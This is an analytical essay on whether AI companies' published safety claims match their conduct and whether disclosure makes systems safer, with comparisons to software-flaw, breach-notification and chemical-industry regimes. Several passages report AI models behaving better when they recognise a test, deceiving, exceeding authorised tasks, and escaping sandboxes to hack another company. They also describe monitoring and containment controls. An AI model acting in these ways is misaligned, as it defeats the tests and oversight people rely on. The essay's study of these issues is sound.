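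Shareholders may also have a rational reason to discount the gravest warnings, since they have nothing more to lose once the company is bankrupt. Investors would therefore probably care much more about disclosures that affect revenue, lawsuits and customer losses than about the catastrophes that safety frameworks mostly cover.

No published study appears to have measured how investors react to a system card, a risk report or a missed safety commitment. Anthropic's listing makes such a study possible, since its shares now trade every day and it publishes these documents several times a year. A researcher could compare the share price just before and after each document appears. But system cards usually come out on the same day as the models they describe, so it would be hard to separate investors' reaction to the card from their reaction to the model.

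## Whether published safety claims match what vendors do

Several groups of researchers have scored AI companies on whether they keep their safety promises. Outsiders rarely see how a company behaves internally, so most of these scores are based on what the companies have published about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic attempt to check vendors' safety claims against their conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers commitments companies began making in July 2023. Four researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two of them separately scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the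 rest.

The 16 companies scored about 53 percent on average for their commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, though Apple had signed them only in July 2024. The average was just 17 percent for protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

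A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a signatory that discloses nothing fails, even where secrecy protects security. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, but many got them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. The researchers also could not tell whether a company had acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

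The 53 percent is therefore the share of indicators for which a persistent reader could find evidence. The companies may have kept a larger or smaller share of their promises, and the figure doesn't establish EPIC's claim that all seven original companies failed to fulfil their pledges.

### Two later indexes

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing to keep control of far more powerful AI.

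| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | B- | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- | D | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D | D- | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | D- | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | D- | F | F |

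The panel graded every company higher for sharing information than for existential safety. So in its view, a company can be fairly open and still lack an adequate plan for the largest risks.

These grades are averages of seven people's opinions. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and took the last four places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, or not answering may have lowered these companies' grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The institute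 stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face hack.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering areas including training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the finished model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

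The drop from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies. In 2024 they scored companies that had submitted reports for the purpose, but in 2025 they had to collect the information themselves for six of the thirteen. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

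IBM came first in this index but scored only 53 percent on the White House commitments. OpenAI, which led on the commitments, came second to last among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index. Both rankings may be right, since they cover different questions and dates, but a vendor can quote whichever one ranks it higher. The rankings are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

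In the index, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it published. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any safer.

### When a safety score measures general ability

Ren and colleagues checked how closely safety scores follow models' general ability to find benchmarks open to safety-washing. If the two rise almost together, the score does not measure a separate gain in safety.

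They started with ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into a single ability score using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That one score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among their 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by ability and by safety, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, the formula is

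**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are opposite, and a figure near 0 means they are unrelated.

This example uses five invented models and two invented safety tests. The number in brackets is the model's rank, from 1 (lowest score) to 5 (highest).

| Model | General ability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
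|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 40 (1) | 52 (1) | 70 (3) |
| **Q** | 50 (2) | 61 (3) | 90 (5) |
| **R** | 60 (3) | 59 (2) | 60 (1) |
| **S** | 70 (4) | 74 (4) | 85 (4) |
| **T** | 80 (5) | 83 (5) | 65 (2) |

On test A, only Q and R change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B, Σd² is 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

A vendor that replaced model P with T, a larger model of the same design, could advertise that the score on test A rose from 52 to 83 and leave out that the score on test B fell from 70 to 65.

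Scores on ETHICS, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.81. The ability tests correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average, so these two "safety" benchmarks look much like ability tests. About half the safety benchmarks followed this pattern. Several common bias tests did not, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of flattery and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

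A property can still be valuable when the correlation is high, because users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

Later tests better separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models knowingly say false things under pressure. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour, found it largely unrelated to general ability. One of the most capable models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also among the most vulnerable.

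A vendor cannot count on a larger model to improve its safety scores, but it can choose which test to report. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents. Eighteen models had results on three of the tests, which ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, came first for not completing harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. It may have come first partly because it is weak, since the harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe. On another test's headline measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the models.

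Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Two of their measures seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was only 0.02 when they included 18 models. They ran each model once per test and describe their analyses as exploratory. The problems extend beyond tests of agents. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

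### Late cards and looser rules

Vendors sometimes release a model without publishing safety results. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card, which critics said violated commitments Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, and it published a card later that month. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying the model was not at the frontier. Each company relied on its own classification of a model that people outside the company were already using.

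In March 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro, according to the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"). OpenAI's Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro. The post describes GPT-5.4 Pro as probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks. As far as the post's writers know, OpenAI released the model without safety tests, but it may have run tests it did not publish.

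Other documents exist but contain little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that, of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, 99.6 percent had a model card and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. Many of these fields stated only that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how it had been tested. That statement is true of nearly every model, so nobody could use it to show that a developer had broken its word.

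xAI did publish a rule that outsiders could check. Its full safety framework, which came out in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 percent, Gallagher reports. Few frameworks are this easy to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power, and that outside checks on compliance remain limited. Without such a limit, a dispute can turn on wording, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

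Several companies have loosened their rules instead of breaking them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

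Kaplan's reason is somewhat persuasive, because if one careful company stops and the others continue, a developer that takes fewer precautions may build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Some frameworks have also become broader as the pledges weakened. Google's, for example, now covers manipulation and models used only inside the company.

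Weaker promises are also easier to keep, so a good compliance record is weak evidence of safety.

### How an honest result can mislead

A vendor may run a test properly and report the result accurately, but still give readers the wrong idea of how its product behaves if it tested a different version. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been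 running on the new model.

Vendors can also change a product's behaviour with safeguards that users don't know about. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, without explicitly telling users, added a background security measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks. A customer who relied on the published scores might get a weaker system than expected.

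Tests also cover only a small fraction of the use that follows. A vendor whose model fails in 1 percent of conversations would still see no failures in about 5 percent of 300-conversation tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean result can't rule out a rate just below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 1 percent, a million real conversations would produce about 10,000 failures. Some failures also appear only after many exchanges, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-4o on longer conversations about self-harm.

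The hardest problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. A model might misbehave in 5 percent of real situations but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises four tests in five, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. Running more of the same tests would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that, in one set of automated tests, the model remarked in about 13 percent of conversations that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Readers can't work out from this how much to adjust the card's other results.

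Safety claims are also hard to compare across vendors. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Scores of 90 and 95 percent may therefore be weak evidence of which product is safer, even if both were reported honestly.

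### Can a bad result be an advertisement?

People who think disclosure is more than marketing can point to published results that make vendors look bad. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its previous models, and wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

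Anthropic has also corrected a published risk assessment. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models as very low. It later raised the rating to low because the original report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on those platforms to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw allowed this for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology.

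But an alarming result can also advertise a model's power. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. A security company reading that card would learn that the model was dangerous and that it might be the best tool available. Critics had already accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse. OpenAI released it nine months later.

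The argument that disclosures are marketing fits some admissions much better than others. A company that says its model can break into well-defended networks may attract customers and investors. Admitting that contractors got into the model without its filters advertises nothing except perhaps the company's honesty, and it gives regulators and plaintiffs something to use against the company. Anthropic's admissions of its own errors are therefore better evidence of candour than its accounts of what Mythos Preview could do.

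Despite this candour, the earlier documents were inaccurate. Anthropic may have believed its "very low" rating in February, but it had overlooked the contractor platforms, and outside readers had little chance of noticing the omission.

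## Whether publication makes systems safer

A vendor can publish accurate documents and keep every promise in them while its models are no safer than if it had published nothing. Even if vendors that publish more have safer models, that may be because careful companies both test more and write more. Publication makes a system safer only if it leads someone to do something they would otherwise have done later or not at all.

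### Five possible paths

Publication could lead to a safer system in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Path | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| **Writing the document forces the work** | Staff run a test or repair a safeguard because they have to report on it, before any outsider reads the report |
| **Outsiders find errors** | A reader identifies a flaw, and the vendor then changes the system as well as the document |
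| **Rivals copy good practice** | Another vendor adopts a published test or safeguard that it had no plans for |
| **Officials act** | A regulator relies on the document to demand a change, and the vendor makes it |
| **The vendor fears embarrassment** | Vendors fix problems faster when they expect the public to learn of them |

Most of the evidence on whether publication makes AI systems safer is inside the companies. An outsider can see that a vendor published a test and later improved its score, but not whether the engineers had already planned the improvement. Older industries offer better evidence because researchers can compare states that adopted a law earlier with those that adopted it later, and flaws that became public with those that did not.

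### Publishing software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can tell only the vendor or tell everyone. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The data came from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. If a secret flaw had a steady 1 percent chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 would cut the wait to 40 days.

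The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses data from the study, found the opposite in a simple comparison, with publicly disclosed flaws staying unpatched for longer. It suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post estimated that patches took about 35 percent longer under private disclosure, which would agree with Arora and colleagues. But that estimate is shaky. The post calls part of its calculation "hand waving", and its statistical results fit its conclusion only if it described the disclosure variable backwards, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means an earlier patch.

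Comparisons of AI vendors can mislead in a similar way. A vendor that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds may appear to have a more dangerous model than one that barely looks.

The publicity that Arora and colleagues studied came largely from outsiders, so a vendor could not avoid it by keeping quiet. With a system card, the vendor decides which flaws to include. A closer AI equivalent is a jailbreak published by an independent researcher. But a software patch usually closes one identifiable hole, whereas training a model to refuse one attack may leave it open to variations.

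### Whether attackers benefit

Publishing a flaw also informs people who want to exploit it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 companies to compare publicly announced flaws with flaws first reported through limited channels. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the companies.

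The total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In an article for LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham take this as a sign that full disclosure also led defenders to protect themselves faster. The advantage to attackers was greater when many flaws came out at once, which suggests that they struck when security staff were busy.

According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that when someone published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a critical head start and security teams took longer to fix the flaw once the patch came out. Kenna sold software for managing such flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

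For AI vendors, these findings favour publishing how often a safeguard fails while withholding the attack that defeats it, at least until there is a fix. Once a fix exists, a vendor that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded, and those copies may remain vulnerable indefinitely.

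### What breach notices achieved

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone might have obtained their personal data, and other states followed at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used those differences to estimate the effect on identity theft from 2002 to 2009. By the end of that period, 45 states had such a law. In simplified form, their model was

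**theft(s, t) = β × law(s, t) + controls(s, t) + state effect(s) + period effect(t) + error**

Here theft is the identity theft that victims in state s reported in half-year t, and law is 1 if the state had a notification law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β therefore measures how far identity theft departed from its expected level once a law took effect.

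Romanosky and colleagues found that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of about 2 percent. Romanosky and colleagues also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed their laws sooner, which could have distorted the result, and found no such pattern.

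A breach notification law can work in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies may improve their security to avoid sending notices. Only the second makes the data itself safer. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term.

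Romanosky and colleagues pointed out that counts of breaches are hard to interpret because a new law reveals breaches that companies would previously have hidden. Recorded breaches can therefore rise while actual breaches fall. Still, the research gives little reason to think that notification made companies much more secure. If the laws did reduce identity theft, much of the reduction may have come from people protecting themselves.

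The details of the laws also mattered. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a combination of other states, weighted to approximate what would have happened without it. Basic notification and a right to sue each reduced reports of identity theft by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify state regulators and applying the law to encrypted data each reduced them by about 10 percent. But laws that required notice even when a company judged the risk to be low increased reports by about 5 percent. People who get too many notices may stop reading them, or the notices may lead victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored.

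SB 53's incident reports to California's emergency office resemble the notices to regulators that Kesari found effective, but the law defines "incident" so narrowly that the reports will omit many failures.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The closest precedent for voluntary AI safety frameworks is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. Public confidence in the industry had collapsed, largely because of the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to reduce waste but set no amount, so each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the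 association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

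Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than other companies. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies found no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

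Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large improvement since joining the programme, even though joining had not made it improve any faster than other companies. An AI vendor whose models become safer after it publishes a framework could likewise wrongly credit the framework for the improvement.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which could turn to a government regulator. The inspection body twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can judge a company's performance and impose penalties.

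Responsible Care later became stricter, with mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If that is right, outsiders helped to fix it by publishing a critical study.

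### Why compulsory reporting matters

That critical study was possible only because federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. The companies' self-assessments could not have supported the same comparison.

The emissions reports may also have changed how companies behaved. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Konar and Cohen, which found that the companies whose shares fell most after the figures came out went on to cut their emissions the most. Those companies may have had the most room to improve, but the reports did give investors a figure to react to.

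| Regime | Could the company stay silent? | What outsiders could compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure of software flaws** | Often not, because outsiders could publish | Time taken to release a patch | Vendors released patches sooner |
| **Breach notification** | Not legally | Notices, with requirements that varied by state | Mixed evidence on identity theft; no fall in recorded breaches |
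| **Toxic emissions reports** | Not legally | Pounds of each chemical | The companies with the largest share-price falls made the largest cuts |
| **Responsible Care** | Yes, about most of its performance | Little from the programme itself | Members improved no faster than other companies |

The disclosure regimes with some evidence of benefit gave companies little choice about disclosure, so that evidence offers little support for voluntary system cards. It is more relevant to the new state laws, although developers still write much of the material those laws require. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks under both the California and EU laws.

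Mandatory disclosure doesn't guarantee a benefit, even when the information is very simple. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 percent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that this result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Similarly, after an unusually bad incident, an AI vendor's next few months would probably look better whether or not it changed its safeguards.

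### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made its largest known safety changes after the Hugging Face hack. In August 2026 it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest frontier training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox. The company also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

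The new monitoring inspects a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token. It sends suspicious activity to automated investigators, which check what the model did for signs of data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and that many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

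The hack is the most likely cause of these changes. Once OpenAI knew that its models had broken into another company, it had good reason to improve containment even if the public never found out. But publication may have been how OpenAI learned this, since Reuters' sources said it realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's post. The letter from fifteen attorneys general two weeks earlier had added official pressure.

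An older published promise may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* indicates that models had reached that level. Continuing development without those safeguards would have carried legal risk under SB 53. Because the hack, the official letter and the threshold came at about the same time, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

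The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed hacks by its own models but said it did not need to slow down, so disclosing an incident doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Companies may respond differently because of how serious their incidents were, how good their containment was, or how much they were willing to give up.

The August changes did not solve OpenAI's containment problem. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according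 to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The second pause is better evidence of the effect of incidents than of publication. OpenAI had already announced tighter controls in August, and a model still got further than it should have. The November post describes rules that were already in force, so reactions to the post could not have caused them. Its main contribution to safety may come later, if other labs copy the rules or someone catches OpenAI breaking them.

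### Safety cases and a cancelled release

OpenAI's plan for safety cases is a recent example of how writing a document might force a company to do safety work. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft.

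By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. A researcher who has to explain why a model cannot escape may discover that nobody has tested one of its network connections. This benefit comes from having to write the argument and from a reviewer's power to reject it, so it doesn't depend on publication. Publishing the safety case would let outsiders look for mistakes the reviewers missed, but it might also make staff write more defensively.

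Internal testing also seems to explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

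The public learned of the failed tests only after OpenAI had acted on them, so outsiders' reactions could not have caused the decision. The prospect of publication may have influenced it, though. If OpenAI had released the model, California law would have required it to publish a transparency report, and customers would soon have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions. Attorneys general were already investigating the company. But OpenAI could have made the same decision simply because a deceptive agent that ignores limits is a bad product. Emails or minutes showing that executives discussed how the results would look in a system card would be much better evidence that publication mattered.

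### What labs learn from one another

In the clearest case of publication improving safety, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. No law required the review, and it allowed Anthropic to warn victims. The announcement was useful because it described a kind of failure that another lab could look for in its own logs.

Safety frameworks also spread after one company published its own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but METR had promoted the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The other companies might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example, perhaps with different contents.

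Labs can also copy each other's retreats, since a company can weaken a commitment with less embarrassment after a competitor has publicly done so. The leading developers may have retreated from their pledges to pause partly for this reason, although competition might have led them to do so even if all their frameworks had been secret.

There is less evidence that labs adopt one another's tests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company got a useful check from a competent outsider, but they had arranged it privately. There appears to be no well-documented case of a lab adopting a rival's published safety test and then fixing a fault it revealed.

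### Conditions for success

The older regimes suggest that disclosure works better when outsiders can compare companies, when someone who receives the information can act on it, and when a false report carries a real penalty. According to the Tuck School of Business, successful self-regulation also usually involves impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. AI disclosure only partly meets these conditions.

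The weakest point is that AI vendors' test results are hard to compare, whereas a regulator can measure a pound of a chemical the same way at every plant. A common test would help, but it would need to be replaced often because vendors could train for it.

More people can act on AI disclosures, but few of them can stop a release. Other labs can look for the same fault and attorneys general can investigate, but customers and outside evaluators cannot block a model's release. The people a faulty model might harm often cannot protect themselves. Someone who receives a data breach notice can freeze their credit, but a bystander who learns that a model can help design a weapon has no equivalent step to take.

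AI vendors face penalties for false statements, but those penalties do little to stop a vendor from skipping a test or leaving out a bad result. Toxic emissions laws reduced this problem by specifying which chemicals a plant had to report.

Researchers studied breach notification laws by comparing states, but they will struggle to measure the effects of the new AI laws that way. A developer generally trains one model for the whole country, so users in a state without a law get much the same product as users in California. Very few developers are large enough to fall under the heavier duties, which also rules out most comparisons between companies.

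A comparison within each company would be more promising. The summaries that SB 53 requires cover catastrophic risks but not ordinary failures. If publication speeds up repairs, the time between finding and fixing a fault should have fallen more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary failures after January 2026. The Hugging Face hack would complicate the comparison, because it gave developers another reason to concentrate on catastrophic risks that year. Researchers would also need records of when staff found and fixed each fault. Vendors do not normally publish these records but could show them to outside evaluators.
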